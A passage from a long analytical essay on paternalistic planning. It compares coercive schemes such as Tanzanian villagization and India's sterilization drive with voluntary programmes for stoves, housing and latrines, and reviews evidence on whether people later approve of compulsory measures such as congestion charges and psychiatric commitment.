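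Pelras and Renk had no survey of trust, so they checked other explanations. The number of clinics and health workers had not fallen more in the most coercive states. Mothers there breastfed for as long as before, which suggests they had not become less careful about their children's health in general. Voters in those states were more likely to reject the ruling party. These findings make distrust the most likely cause. The drive also seems to have failed to achieve its own aim, since birth rates fell no faster in states that had sterilized more people.

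Villagization also had a lasting effect on political attitudes. Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues (2022), in *State-Building in a Diverse Society*, compared Tanzanians who were in primary school during the scheme with people slightly older or younger, across districts where officials had moved more or fewer people into villages. About two decades after the scheme ended, those who had been schoolchildren in the most heavily villagized districts identified more strongly with the nation than with their ethnic group. They also trusted institutions such as the state media more and had more respect for the state's authority, but they approved more of one-party rule and demanded less democratic accountability.

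Carlitz and colleagues attribute this to political lessons in the new schools, because the effect appears only among people who attended primary school at the time. This doesn't show that the adults whom soldiers loaded onto trucks forgave the government. The Indian and Central African studies measure how families responded to coercive medicine, while the Tanzanian one measures what children learned from the state. A government that looked only at the later surveys could take the results of its lessons as evidence that the villages had succeeded.

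### Smallpox, sewers and compulsory vaccination

Scott chose schemes that had failed, as his subtitle makes clear. These cases can show how a scheme goes wrong. To estimate how often similar schemes go wrong, a researcher would also need to count those that combined all of Scott's elements and turned out well or were merely disappointing.

Some of the greatest successes in public health came from central planners. In 1967, when smallpox was still infecting more than ten million people a year, the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later. Lowes and Montero cite research finding that a campaign to treat yaws, a disfiguring skin disease, greatly increased schooling in Ghana and that eliminating river blindness led to population growth in Burkina Faso.

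The smallpox planners changed their method as they went. They had meant to vaccinate nearly everyone, but in eastern Nigeria a team led by the American doctor William Foege was short of vaccine, so it searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one. This worked so well that other countries adopted it. The method depended on local knowledge, because health workers had to ask villagers, schoolchildren and market traders where the sick people were.

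Even this campaign used force. The historian Paul Greenough described in 1995 how vaccinators in South Asia sometimes broke into homes and held people down. He warned that the resentment this caused could damage later campaigns, and Pelras and Renk found such damage after the sterilizations.

London's sewers show that a planner can succeed with a mistaken theory. They protected people from cholera regardless of what residents or the engineer who built them believed about its cause. In the 1840s, reformers such as Edwin Chadwick believed that foul smells caused disease. They had cesspools emptied into the Thames, from which many Londoners drank, and probably made the cholera epidemic of 1848–49 worse. The engineer Joseph Bazalgette, also working from the smell theory, later built sewers that carried the waste away to the east of the city. When cholera returned in 1866, it was worst in the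 East End, which his system did not yet fully serve.

In 1853, England passed a law requiring parents to have infants vaccinated against smallpox. The vaccine worked, but it was usually passed from one child's arm to another's, which could occasionally spread syphilis. Many parents refused, and tens of thousands of people marched against the law in Leicester in 1885. Leicester came to rely on finding cases quickly, isolating them and quarantining their contacts, an approach similar to the one that later helped eradicate the disease. In 1898, Parliament allowed parents to claim a conscientious exemption.

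These planners had an easier task than Nyerere did. Smallpox behaves in much the same way in Leicester and Bihar, whereas what makes a good farm site can differ from one valley to the next. Vaccination takes a minute and a sewer takes almost no effort to use, but communal farming depends on people working willingly every season. Health officials could also tell whether their method was working by counting cases of disease. Tanzanian officials counted people moved and villages founded, and those numbers could rise while harvests fell.

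The sleeping-sickness campaigns had the first two of these advantages, since they used injections against a single disease, but they still harmed many patients. An easy technical problem is therefore not enough to prevent harm. The successes also weren't purely paternalistic. Smallpox vaccination also protects the recipient's neighbours, which gives a state a reason to require it that doesn't apply to telling a farmer where to live.

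### Ignorance or unchecked power

Sorting schemes by what the planners knew and by whether anyone could stop them helps to separate the two explanations.

| | Opponents could stop or escape the scheme | Opponents had little power to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Planners lacked or ignored important facts | Thaba-Tseka: residents cut the fences and kept their cattle | Tanzanian villages: officials moved millions of people, many to poor land |
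| Planners had the important facts | English vaccination: parents won an exemption | Atoxyl: French teams kept using a drug they knew could blind people |

If ignorance caused most of the harm, the schemes in the top row should have turned out much worse than those in the bottom row. If unchecked power caused most of it, the schemes in the right-hand column should have turned out worse, as they did. But these are a few well-known cases, and the Tanzanian scheme was also far larger than the one in Lesotho.

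A peanut scheme in colonial Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, helps with the problem of size. After the Second World War, the British government and a subsidiary of Unilever planned to clear three million acres and grow peanuts. They surveyed the land for nine weeks, mostly from the air, and missed that the clay soil hardened in the dry season. By 1950 they had cleared less than a tenth of the land and harvested fewer peanuts than they had planted. These planners knew as little as Nyerere's, but the losses fell largely on British taxpayers, whose parliament could question the scheme, and the government abandoned it. Tanganyikans had no vote on the scheme, but it didn't require moving millions of them.

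How planners respond to a warning reveals more than what they knew at the start, because if ignorance is the problem, they should change course once they learn the facts. In Dodoma, villagers threw out an agricultural officer who refused to discuss a plan to absorb their private plots into a communal field. When a member of parliament and the party's own district chairman sided with the villagers, the party barred the first from standing again and put the second under house arrest. A specialist predicted that crowding people and animals together would wear out the soil. Nyerere eventually learned that officials had destroyed homes and chosen sites without water. He criticized them but said it was "absurd to pretend that these cases were typical", and he continued the program.

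The French doctors also knew that atoxyl could cause blindness. Other colonial powers had stopped using it about a decade earlier, but it was easy to inject, and the next cheapest drug cost almost seven times as much. The blindness usually appeared after the team had left. The patients could not refuse, and the people who could have stopped the injections did not suffer the effects.

Scott claims that even with more time and skill, the Tanzanian state could not have gathered and used enough information to make villagization work, because farming varied too much from place to place. No one has tested this directly. If he is right, the state's power does not fully explain the failure, because an elected government with the same plan would also have chosen bad sites. It would probably have moved fewer people before it had to stop.

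A better test would list schemes as governments announced them, before anyone knew how they would turn out. Researchers could record what advice the planners had received and whether the people affected could vote, sue or leave, and then compare the results. Differences within a single scheme would help too, though they can mislead. Nyerere's government largely spared Kilimanjaro and the West Lake region, which had produced many of its senior officials. But people there already lived close together and grew valuable export crops, so the government also had less reason to move them.

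India comes closest to a case where only the balance of power changed. In January 1977 Indira Gandhi called an election, and her government abruptly halted the sterilization drive. Officials had known for months that people were being forced, so new information is unlikely to explain the timing. She lost in March. Pelras and Renk found lower vaccination rates mostly among children born after her defeat, when officials no longer had targets to enforce by the same means and many parents still stayed away.

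## What people did with stoves, houses and latrines they were free to refuse

An Indian mother who kept her baby from the vaccinator in 1978 may have distrusted the vaccine, the government or both. A refusal is easier to interpret when the programme is voluntary. If a charity offers a family a stove and nobody punishes them for not using it, whether they use it probably depends at least partly on the stove itself.

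Even so, a refusal could reflect either side's mistake. The family may underrate the danger of smoke, or the charity may have overrated its stove. In studies in India, many people accepted stoves, houses or latrines and then neglected them or gave them up. In Seattle and Nairobi, by contrast, many more people took up an offer once planners removed an obstacle.

### Clean stoves in Orissa

The World Health Organization has estimated that smoke from household cooking fires causes 4.3 million deaths a year. In 2006 Gram Vikas, an Indian charity, began offering villagers in Orissa (now Odisha) a mud stove with an enclosed flame and a chimney. Each stove cost about $12.50 to build. Households paid about 75 cents and supplied the mud and some labour. In laboratory tests, the stove burned less wood than a traditional one and gave off less smoke indoors.

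Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone (2016), in *Up in Smoke*, tested the stove in real kitchens. A lottery decided when each of about 2,600 households in 44 villages would be offered one. A third could have a stove at once, a third about two years later, and the rest at the end. The researchers followed the households for four years and compared those that had been offered a stove with neighbours who were still waiting.

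In the first year, households offered a new stove cooked about 3.5 more meals a week on a clean stove in good condition than the others, out of about fourteen. By the third year, as stoves cracked and chimneys clogged, the difference had fallen to 1.8 meals. Gram Vikas then repaired and rebuilt many of the stoves, and in the fourth year the difference rose to 4.0. These figures are averages across families, some of whom cooked almost everything on the new stove while others never used it.

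In the first year, the women who did the cooking had 7.5% less carbon monoxide in their breath, a sign that they were inhaling less smoke. From the second year on, the researchers detected no difference, even after the repairs. They also found no improvement in lung function, coughs, birth weight or infant deaths. Households offered a stove burned as much wood as before and spent about half an hour more each year on repairs.

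Roughly speaking, two things determine what an offer achieves:

effect of the offer = extra use × benefit per unit of use

A stove can fail to reduce smoke exposure because people rarely use it or because it works poorly. An earlier trial in Guatemala, called RESPIRE, helps to separate these causes because fieldworkers inspected a more expensive stove every week and arranged free repairs. With nearly full use, women's exposure to carbon monoxide fell by about 60%. If the Orissa stove had worked as well, and the benefit had been proportional to the number of meals cooked on it, using it for a quarter of meals would have cut exposure by about 15%. The actual reduction was half that, so low use probably explains much of the disappointing result but not all of it. Families in Orissa also used the stove incorrectly, for example by leaving its second opening uncovered.

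Even the Guatemalan women did not become clearly healthier. Hanna and colleagues note that the women's lung function did not improve and that doctors did not diagnose significantly fewer cases of pneumonia among children. Kitchens may be so smoky that removing 60% of the smoke is not enough. Chimneys also send smoke into the village, where people still breathe it.

The planners may therefore well have been wrong about health. If so, a woman who let her stove crack lost little by it. They also seem to have missed things that mattered to households. In the first year, about 28% of those who turned the stove down said it was inconvenient, because they had no room for it or it didn't suit their family's size.

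Use recovered after the repairs in the fourth year, so breakage explains much of the decline. But it recovered only to about four extra meals a week, so breakage can't explain why people used the stove so little when it was new. There is little sign that people resented others deciding for them, since villages agreed to take part and households could decline, although their only choice was this stove or none.

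Hanna and colleagues think many households may have reasonably decided that the stove was not worth the trouble. They acknowledge that their trial can't show whether the stove was poor or whether people used it badly because they expected little from it.

### Satisfaction without use

At the end of the four years, the researchers asked the stove's owners to rate their satisfaction from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The average rating was 2.87, and 89% said they would recommend the stove to others. Of those, 63% gave less smoke as a reason and 58% gave less fuel. On average, though, the stove saved no fuel, and its effect on smoke had disappeared years earlier.

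Politeness may explain some of this, since people who connect an interviewer with the charity may not want to seem ungrateful. Respondents had also heard about the stove's advantages in their training. Households that no longer had a stove weren't asked the question. Among households that had not built or rebuilt one, the share who said they weren't interested rose from 7% in the first year to about 26% in the fourth.

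People can also be satisfied with something they seldom use. A family might be glad to have a second stove for days when guests come, without wanting to clean its chimney every week. They would truthfully tell an interviewer that they like it. The planner has made them slightly better off, but not in the way intended, because clearing a kitchen of smoke requires using the stove for nearly every meal.

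Using a stove takes effort every day, while saying that one is satisfied with it takes none. Continued use is therefore better evidence than stated satisfaction that the people who decide how a household cooks think the stove is worth the effort. It is not evidence that they are right, because their judgment depends on what they believe about smoke. It also does not show that everyone in the household agrees, since a daughter-in-law who would love a cleaner kitchen may have no say in how it is run.

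### Houses in Ahmedabad

In the 1980s, women in the slums of Ahmedabad who rolled cheap cigarettes called beedis campaigned for subsidized housing through their union, the Self Employed Women's Association. In 1987 the union held a lottery for 110 houses, open to members who earned less than 700 rupees a month. All 497 eligible women entered. The city's development authority took six years to find land and build the houses, which stood 7.5 miles from the centre. Every winner paid the 900-rupee deposit. The rent was less than half what the women who lost the lottery were paying on average.

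Barnhardt, Field and Pande (2016), in *Moving to Opportunity or Isolation?*, traced 443 of the women or their families in 2007, fourteen years after the houses were ready. Of the winners, 34% had never moved in, 32% had moved in and later left, and 34% still lived there. Winners had somewhat better housing on average, with sturdier roofs and more private toilets. But they earned no more than the losers, their health was no better, and their children had not stayed in school longer.

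Winners also had weaker social ties. One winner's husband said of the new neighbourhood, "you could die there and no one would know it". Among losers, 93% had someone they could borrow from or lend to in everyday emergencies, and the figure was about nine percentage points lower for winners. When an earthquake, riots or an epidemic hit the city, losers received an average of 71 rupees from friends and relatives, while winners reported receiving nothing. Winners' grown-up children lived further away and visited less often.

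These women had expressed their preference about as clearly as anyone can. They had campaigned for the housing, entered the lottery and paid the deposit, yet two-thirds of them ended up living elsewhere. A planner who rejected paternalism and did as the women asked could have built the same houses. Planners who defer to what people say can therefore still build something those people will abandon.

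However, the women entered the lottery in 1987, before anyone had chosen a site for the houses, so they could hardly have said how they would feel about living there. They had asked for a secure, affordable home, and they got one a long way from everyone they knew. They may have known the site by the time they paid the deposit, but not what it was like to live there.

The planners seem to have missed how much the women relied on their neighbours. Among winners who left and gave a reason, 76% mentioned some form of isolation. The lease also gave people little reason to stay. Residents could become owners after twenty years, but only if all 110 winners stayed and paid their rent throughout.

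Some winners who left made money from the house. By 2007, 34% of winners had illegally sold their unit and 15% were renting it out. Some may have liked the house but preferred the money. Barnhardt and colleagues argue that a sale could not recover the house's full value, because an illegal buyer had no secure right to stay. They also caution that, with only 110 winners, the study could have missed modest benefits.

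For the third who stayed, the house may have been an improvement. Most said they had chosen it for its price, and they were much more likely than other winners to have worked with their neighbours on a shared problem, such as drains. The freedom to leave probably protected the others. One woman moved back to the city after her son fell seriously ill and she could find no suitable doctor nearby. Families in Tanzania's planned villages had faced similar problems, but officials had tried to prevent them from leaving. If the women of Ahmedabad had been unable to leave, the average winner might have ended up worse off than the average loser, rather than about equally well off.

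Planners could test this explanation by offering similar houses near the centre, or by moving whole neighbourhoods together. If people then stayed, distance from friends and family would be the likely reason others had left; if not, planners would have to look for another cause.

### Latrines in north India

When people defecate in fields, germs reach water, food and children's hands. Indian governments have spent decades building latrines to prevent this. For *Revealed preference for open defecation* (2014), Coffey, Gupta and colleagues surveyed 3,235 rural households in five northern states and asked about each member separately. In over 40% of households with a working latrine, at least one person still defecated in the open.

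People were least likely to use latrines that the government had built for them. About a third of the latrines built entirely by the government had no regular users. In households with a government-built latrine, 54% of people defecated in the open, compared with 16% in households that had built their own without government help. Some of this gap must arise because families who want a latrine are more likely to build one. But the difference remained among families of similar wealth, except the very richest.

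The pits also differed in size, with a median of 42 cubic feet if the government had built the whole latrine and 240 cubic feet if the family had built it without help. In many poor countries, families empty a small pit every few years or dig a new one. *Exposure to open defecation can account for the Indian enigma* attributes the reluctance to do this in rural India to ideas about caste and ritual purity. People associate emptying a pit with untouchability, so many want one large enough to last a generation. By this account, officials who built small pits had missed how much users wanted to avoid emptying them.

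People may also have been misinformed. Among those who defecated outside, 51% said children would be at least as healthy in a village where everyone did so as in one where everyone used a latrine. But better information might not be enough to change their behaviour. Of those who defecated outside despite having a latrine at home, 74% said they found doing so pleasant, comfortable or convenient. Many respondents liked the morning walk, the fresh air and the chance to look at their fields.

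Coffey and colleagues call this a revealed preference for going outside. Villagers interviewed in Bihar for *Understanding Open Defecation in the Age of Swachh Bharat Abhiyan* rejected that idea and described going outside as *majburi*, something a person is forced to do or must endure. "Going outside does not feel good, but what will we do?" one asked. They said government subsidies were too small and too awkwardly designed for poor families to use.

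These accounts may describe different people. A man who owns a latrine but still defecates in the fields has made a choice, but a woman who can't afford one has no chance to show whether she would use it. Those who want a latrine most may also be the least able to get one. Coffey and colleagues found that young women and very old people were the most likely to use an available latrine, but these groups seldom control the household's money. When a household declines to build a latrine, the father may have made that decision.

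Beliefs about cost were another obstacle. Asked to describe a cheap but usable latrine, men listed features that would cost over 21,000 rupees on average. The simple latrines that nearly ended open defecation in Bangladesh cost the equivalent of about 2,500. The men may not have known about cheaper designs, or may have found them unacceptable because their pits fill up.

In 2014 the government began a new campaign, the Swachh Bharat (Clean India) Mission. For *Changes in Open Defecation in Rural North India*, Gupta, Khalid and colleagues (2019) returned in 2018 to households in four of the states. The share of households with a latrine had risen from 37% to 71%, and the share of people who defecated in the open had fallen from 70% to 44%. Among people whose household had a latrine, about 23% defecated in the open in both years.

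This result is more encouraging than the unchanged 23% suggests. The prediction from the 2014 survey was that even if the government built a latrine for every household in these states, about half of the people surveyed would still defecate in the open. But in 2018 well over half of those who defecated in the open had no latrine, so the lack of one was still a large part of the problem. Unless people were hiding what they did, the prediction was too pessimistic.

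They had reason to hide it, because this campaign was not fully voluntary. More than half of households knew of someone in their village whom officials had stopped from defecating outside, fined or threatened with a fine, or threatened with the loss of benefits such as food rations. In a separate survey in the Udaipur district, 45% of people used their latrine where the main reason for building it was pressure from officials, compared with about 80% where the reason was convenience or a lack of open space. Resentment of the pressure may have contributed to this gap, but those who built only under pressure probably also wanted a latrine less to begin with.

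Some families also altered what they received. The government recommended latrines with two pits, so that waste in one could decompose safely while the family used the other. Of the households with two pits, 48% used both at once, which defeats the purpose because neither pit is left unused while its waste decomposes. These families accepted a latrine but did not adopt the planner's way of emptying it.

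It is hard to decide whether planners should respect their reluctance as a value or correct it as a mistake. A larger pit would give them what they want, but they want it partly because they think only people of low caste should handle waste. By Ben-Moshe's test, someone who sincerely holds this view is not falling short of their own standards. A planner could still object to the view because it harms others, but would then no longer be acting only for the recipient's good.

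*The dirty business of eliminating open defecation* points out that a family is fully protected only if its neighbours use toilets too. A mother who understands how disease spreads may therefore see little point in using a latrine when everyone around her goes to the fields. Everyone could gain if they all switched together, even though no one is making a mistake individually.

*Effectiveness of a rural sanitation programme on diarrhoea, soil-transmitted helminth infection* (Clasen, Boisson and colleagues, 2014) compared 50 villages in Odisha that took part in an earlier government campaign with 50 that did not. By the end, 63% of households in the campaign villages had a latrine, against 12% in the others, but diarrhoea was just as common among children in both groups. *The impact of a rural sanitation programme on safe disposal* (Freeman, Majorin and colleagues, 2016) found that even in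 the campaign villages, only about a tenth of households disposed of young children's faeces safely.

Patil, Arnold and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of India's Total Sanitation Campaign on Defecation Behaviors*, found similar results in 80 villages in Madhya Pradesh. In the campaign villages, 73% of adults still defecated in the open, compared with 84% in the other villages, and children's health did not improve. Because open defecation remained so common, neither trial can show whether full use of latrines would have protected the children.

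Persuasion helps a little. In another trial in Odisha, Caruso, Sclar and colleagues, in *Effect of a low-cost, behaviour-change intervention on latrine use*, tested village activities and household visits for people who already had latrines. Use rose by about six percentage points. Some people evidently needed only encouragement or advice, but we can't tell from such a small effect why the others did not change. They may have understood the message and disagreed, or they may never have believed it.

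### When the obstacle was the problem

In the United States, many poor families with government housing vouchers rent in neighbourhoods where children have little chance of escaping poverty. They could be choosing to live near relatives or work, as many women in Ahmedabad did. Peter Bergman, Raj Chetty and colleagues tested whether that was the reason in *Creating Moves to Opportunity*, a study of Seattle and the surrounding county first published in 2019. They offered randomly chosen families help finding a flat, approaching landlords and paying costs such as deposits. Families could use their vouchers wherever they liked.

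With this help, 53% of families moved to neighbourhoods with better prospects, compared with 15% without it. Most families who moved stayed when their leases came up for renewal, and they reported being more satisfied with where they lived. Many families without the help had been unable to get a lease elsewhere, so their low rate of moving did not show that they preferred poor neighbourhoods.

Still, almost half of the families who received help did not move to the recommended areas. Some may have failed to find a flat, and others may have had good reasons to live elsewhere. The programme let families decide where to live. Each family also saw the flat and street before signing, whereas the women in Ahmedabad had entered a lottery for houses that had not yet been built.

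Susanna Berkouwer and Joshua Dean found a different obstacle in Nairobi. In their 2022 study, *Credit, Attention, and Externalities in the Adoption of Energy Efficient Technologies by Low-Income Households*, they offered families a charcoal stove that sold for about $40. The stove cut charcoal spending by about 39%, or roughly $120 a year, so it paid for itself within months. Yet the average family was willing to pay only about $12.

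Many families wanted the stove but did not have the cash, so their unwillingness to pay more was not necessarily short-sightedness or a failure to notice the savings. Letting people pay in instalments over three months doubled the amount they would pay, while drawing their attention to the savings made little difference. About three and a half years later, owners were still saving money and reported fewer breathing problems, although measures such as blood pressure had not improved.

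The Kenyan stove let people spend less on charcoal, which they already wanted to do, and they could see the saving every time they bought fuel. The Orissa stove required more work now in return for better health at some uncertain date. Credit would not have helped there, since the stove was almost free. People can therefore refuse to pay for a stove because they lack the cash, as in Kenya, or because it benefits them too little, as in Orissa.

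### What a study would have to measure

To test whether the planner is right about a stove's health benefits, researchers need to see what happens when people use it properly. They could offer some randomly chosen households the weekly visits and free repairs that fieldworkers provided in Guatemala, and leave the others to manage alone. If the first group breathes less smoke but is no healthier, the planner was wrong about the health benefits. If it is healthier, the planner knows what the other households are missing, but doesn't yet know why they are missing it.

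Hanna and colleagues recommend a selective trial, which economists developed for this problem. Researchers find out the most each household would pay for a stove, then draw a price at random. Households that were willing to pay at least that price can buy one. Because the price is random, some equally keen households get a stove and others don't, so researchers can measure the benefit separately for keen and reluctant households. If the keen ones look after their stoves and still gain nothing, the stove is probably at fault. The Nairobi results suggest also offering a loan to a random half of the households, since a household can bid low because it lacks cash, even if it wants the stove.

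To learn whether people refuse latrines because officials overlooked something they value or because they are mistaken, researchers could give some villages larger pits, others a free emptying service, and others clear information about disease and how slowly pits fill. If information alone persuades people to use latrines, many of them were probably misinformed. If only the larger pits work, the officials' design was the problem. If people still go outside when they have good information, a pit they like and no worry about emptying it, their refusal is much clearer evidence of what they value than any response in the existing surveys.

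Researchers also have to watch the right people for long enough. If the Orissa trial had ended after a year, it would have shown less smoke and suggested that the benefit would last. Sensors can record use without relying on people's answers, which may be merely polite. Vyas, Srivastav and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring open defecation in India using survey questions*, found that asking about individuals uncovers more open defecation than asking one question about the whole household, so researchers who must use surveys should ask about each person. They also need to trace people who have left, as the Ahmedabad researchers did, or they will hear only from those the programme suited.

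None of these measurements would show whether people objected to others deciding for them, which Arad and Rubinstein tried to find out for savings plans. The north Indian latrine surveys come closest. In 2018, people whose household received money to build its own latrine were almost ten percentage points less likely to defecate in the open than those for whom officials hired a contractor. That could be because they valued having made the decision, but Gupta and colleagues also report that the contractors' latrines were typically less well built.

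## Do people come to endorse what was first imposed on them?

A family that dislikes its latrine can stop using it, and a researcher can count how many families do. When a government or a hospital leaves people no choice, their behaviour reveals much less about what they want. Planners who use compulsion therefore often argue that people will endorse it later.

Defenders of idealized preferences have a particular reason to expect people to approve eventually. When a planner has correctly worked out what someone would want if they knew more, living with the result should teach that person much of what they didn't know, so they should come to want it. If they never do, the planner may have been wrong about them.

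In 1972 Gerald Dworkin described strict parenting as a wager that the child will one day see the point of the rules. The child may never see it, and any approval comes long after the parents had to decide. Later approval therefore can't give a planner permission in advance. But if most earlier recipients came to approve, the planner has some reason to expect the same of the next ones.

### The "thank you" theory

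The psychiatrist Alan Stone, who taught law and medicine at Harvard, applied this argument to involuntary commitment in 1975. Many American laws allowed hospitals to detain only people whom a doctor considered dangerous. Stone doubted that psychiatrists could predict danger. He also thought hospitals following a strict version of this rule would release the patients they could treat and detain the ones they couldn't. He wanted the expected benefit to the patient to justify commitment instead.

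Peele (1976), reviewing Stone's *Mental Health and Law*, explains its "thank you" theory, which holds that commitment is acceptable if the patient, after recovering their rationality, would thank the doctors for detaining and treating them against their will. Another reviewer, Robitscher, quotes the conditions Stone attached. The patient must have a serious and reliably diagnosed illness and be incompetent to refuse, and the hospital must be a decent one that can be expected to treat them.

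Stone's own test is whether a "reasonable man" with the patient's illness would give up some freedom in that particular hospital, given the results it gets in similar cases. This is an idealized preference, so a hospital could pass or fail the test whether or not its patients are grateful. Researchers have mostly studied what actual patients say, which is easier to find out.

### A road charge and a smoking ban

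In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers one to two euros each time they entered or left the inner city on a weekday. The mayor had promised not to do this, but the Green party demanded a trial in return for supporting the national government. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, followed public opinion through six surveys of at least 1,600 people each between 2004 and 2011. About two thirds opposed the charge before it began, and around 70% supported it by 2011.

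Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22% during the trial. The city switched the charge off at the end of July, and traffic returned almost to its old level. Seven weeks later, 53% of the city's voters chose to bring the charge back. The Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020) puts support just before the trial at 43%, while TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide* reports that 34% expected to vote yes. Support had fallen during the angry debate before the trial, so part of the later rise may have been a recovery from an unusually low point.

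Eliasson found that self-interest and beliefs about the charge's effects explain only a small part of the change in attitudes, so most of it can't be put down to drivers finding the charge cheaper or more effective than they had feared. In later surveys, the changes of mind that people reported accounted for less than half of the actual shift. People who don't remember opposing the charge can't explain what they learned from it. The later support is good evidence that people were content to live with the charge, but weaker evidence that the planners had known something the public didn't.

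Experience of a charge does seem to affect opinion. Eliasson notes that opinion in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, resembled opinion in Stockholm before the trial. Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* points out that Edinburgh's voters rejected a charge they had never tried. But experience doesn't always lead to majority support. Gothenburg introduced a charge in 2013 and kept it even though most voters opposed it in an advisory referendum the following year.

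Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues surveyed Irish smokers shortly before the ban and again eight or nine months after it began. Support for a total ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46%, and in restaurants from 45% to 77%. 83% of smokers called the law as a whole good or very good, so many approved of it without supporting a total ban in pubs.

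Neither policy was purely paternalistic, since the Irish law protected bar staff from smoke and the Stockholm charge reduced delays for other drivers. A smoker could approve of the ban for the barman's sake and still think it had made their own evenings worse.

### Patients who changed their minds

Psychiatric commitment is closer to pure paternalism, although hospitals also detain people to protect others. In the largest international study, researchers recruited involuntary patients in eleven European countries between 2003 and 2005. They interviewed 2,326 people within a week of admission, then asked them one and three months later to rate the admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). If scores above 5 count as approval, 55% approved after one month and 63% after three. The three-month figure ranged from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one, and differences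 in diagnosis or symptoms did not explain this range.

Many patients never gave an answer. Of 4,651 who were eligible, some left before researchers could speak to them, some were too unwell, and 826 refused. Only 1,497, or 32%, gave a rating at three months. Approval among all eligible patients would be:

overall approval = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

Here *r* is the share who answered, *a* is approval among them, and *u* is the unknown approval among everyone else. With *r* = 0.32 and *a* = 0.63, overall approval could be anywhere from 20% to 88%, though neither extreme is likely. The patients who dropped out between interviews resembled the others in age, diagnosis and symptoms, but nobody knows what those who refused to take part would have said.

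Approval also does not necessarily keep growing. In a linked study at twenty English hospitals, 50% of the patients who answered after three months thought their admission had been justified. After a year, 40% of those interviewed thought so. The researchers reached only 396 of 1,570 eligible patients by then, so some of the difference may come from who was left to answer.

How the hospital treated people may matter too. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* analyses data from ten of the European countries. Among patients whom staff had medicated by force, 58% later approved of their admission, compared with 65% of the others. In the English study, patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to approve a year later. Better care could have led more of them to approve, or some people may be more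 inclined to approve in general.

These studies did not record whether patients had changed their minds, and some may have accepted the admission from the start. Beck and Golowka (1988) looked for such changes in *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's "thank you" theory*. They interviewed 104 patients at a state hospital, and 60 of them again at discharge. Nearly two thirds of the 60 were involuntary patients who had at first doubted the value of their stay, and 15 of these by then thought it had helped.

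For *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999), Gardner and colleagues interviewed 433 voluntary and involuntary patients at two American hospitals, and interviewed 62% of them again after discharge. Of the 64 who had said on arrival that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 now said they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had said they needed it changed their minds. But among the involuntary patients who had denied needing admission, 61% still denied it.

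The patients who changed their minds did not seem grateful. On average, patients felt just as coerced after discharge as on arrival, and no happier about how others had treated them. Similarly, in *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, about two thirds of patients recognized at discharge that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased that it had happened. These patients seem to have accepted the result but still objected to others deciding for them, which is the fourth reading of a refusal.

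Gardner and colleagues quote the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who thought that a patient's later approval doesn't cancel the earlier refusal. In his view, if enough patients come to approve, it may have been right not to give their refusals too much weight. This claim is more careful than Stone's slogan suggests, but it leaves open how many patients are enough.

### Eating disorders

Doctors who treat anorexia often expect patients to change their minds about treatment, because starvation impairs thinking. Guarda and colleagues (2007), in *Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission*, asked patients at an American eating-disorder programme whether they needed to be there, first on arrival and again two weeks later. Of the 46 who did not agree at first, 20 agreed the second time.

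All the adults had formally entered voluntarily, though often under pressure from family or doctors. Parents had admitted the patients under eighteen. Among those who had not seen a need for admission, 17 of 30 adults changed their minds, but only 3 of 16 minors did. The patients with less say in their admission were thus less likely to change their minds, although the numbers are small.

Only 139 of 299 possible participants completed both questionnaires, and those who did not had shorter stays on average. The researchers also counted the midpoint of the five-point scale as not agreeing, so a patient who moved up a single point could be counted as having come to agree. Everyone completed the second questionnaire while still in treatment. *Perspectives on Involuntary Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* notes that such changes could mean that patients had either recovered their ability to decide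 or given up resisting.

Patients often accept compulsory treatment when the alternative is death. In *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010), the 29 young women interviewed thought it appropriate when anorexia threatened a patient's life. A 2026 review, *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, finds several reports of gratitude among young patients, particularly those who had good relationships with their families and carers.

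Gratitude can also coexist with regret. Kotilahti, Ruusunen and colleagues (2026), in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders*, interviewed twenty Finns who had lived with an eating disorder for years, twelve of whom had received involuntary treatment. One was grateful that the treatment had improved her physical health, but called both of her stays awful and said she wished they hadn't happened. A yes-or-no survey question would not have captured both reactions.

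Other recent studies give the "thank you" theory little support. For *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025) interviewed nine patients with schizophrenia. None thought their whole stay had been necessary, and they believed support at home could have prevented it. *Patient experiences of coercion in mental healthcare* (Nyttingnes, Husum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 291 qualitative studies. Of these, 279 included at least one patient's negative account and 167 included at least one positive account. If patients usually became grateful later, studies that questioned them after an involuntary admission should contain more positive accounts than those that questioned them during it, but the difference was very small. Because the review counts studies, not patients, it can't show what share of patients approve.

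### Why people may approve of a mistake

People tend to see an outcome more favorably when they can't change it. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert (2002) had photography students choose one of their own two prints to keep. Some could swap it for the other over the next few days, while others had to make a final choice. Those who could not swap ended up liking their print more than those who could.

Kristin Laurin found a similar effect with public policy in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably in the days after it took effect than in the days before, though they had hardly had time to discover any benefits. A planner should therefore expect some increase in approval even for a bad policy, although this effect doesn't explain why support in Stockholm kept rising for years.

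If welfare is a state of mind, the contentment of people who have adjusted to an intervention counts as a benefit, whatever caused it. But people also adjust to being left alone, so a planner who points to this contentment would have to show that it is greater than it would have been without the intervention.

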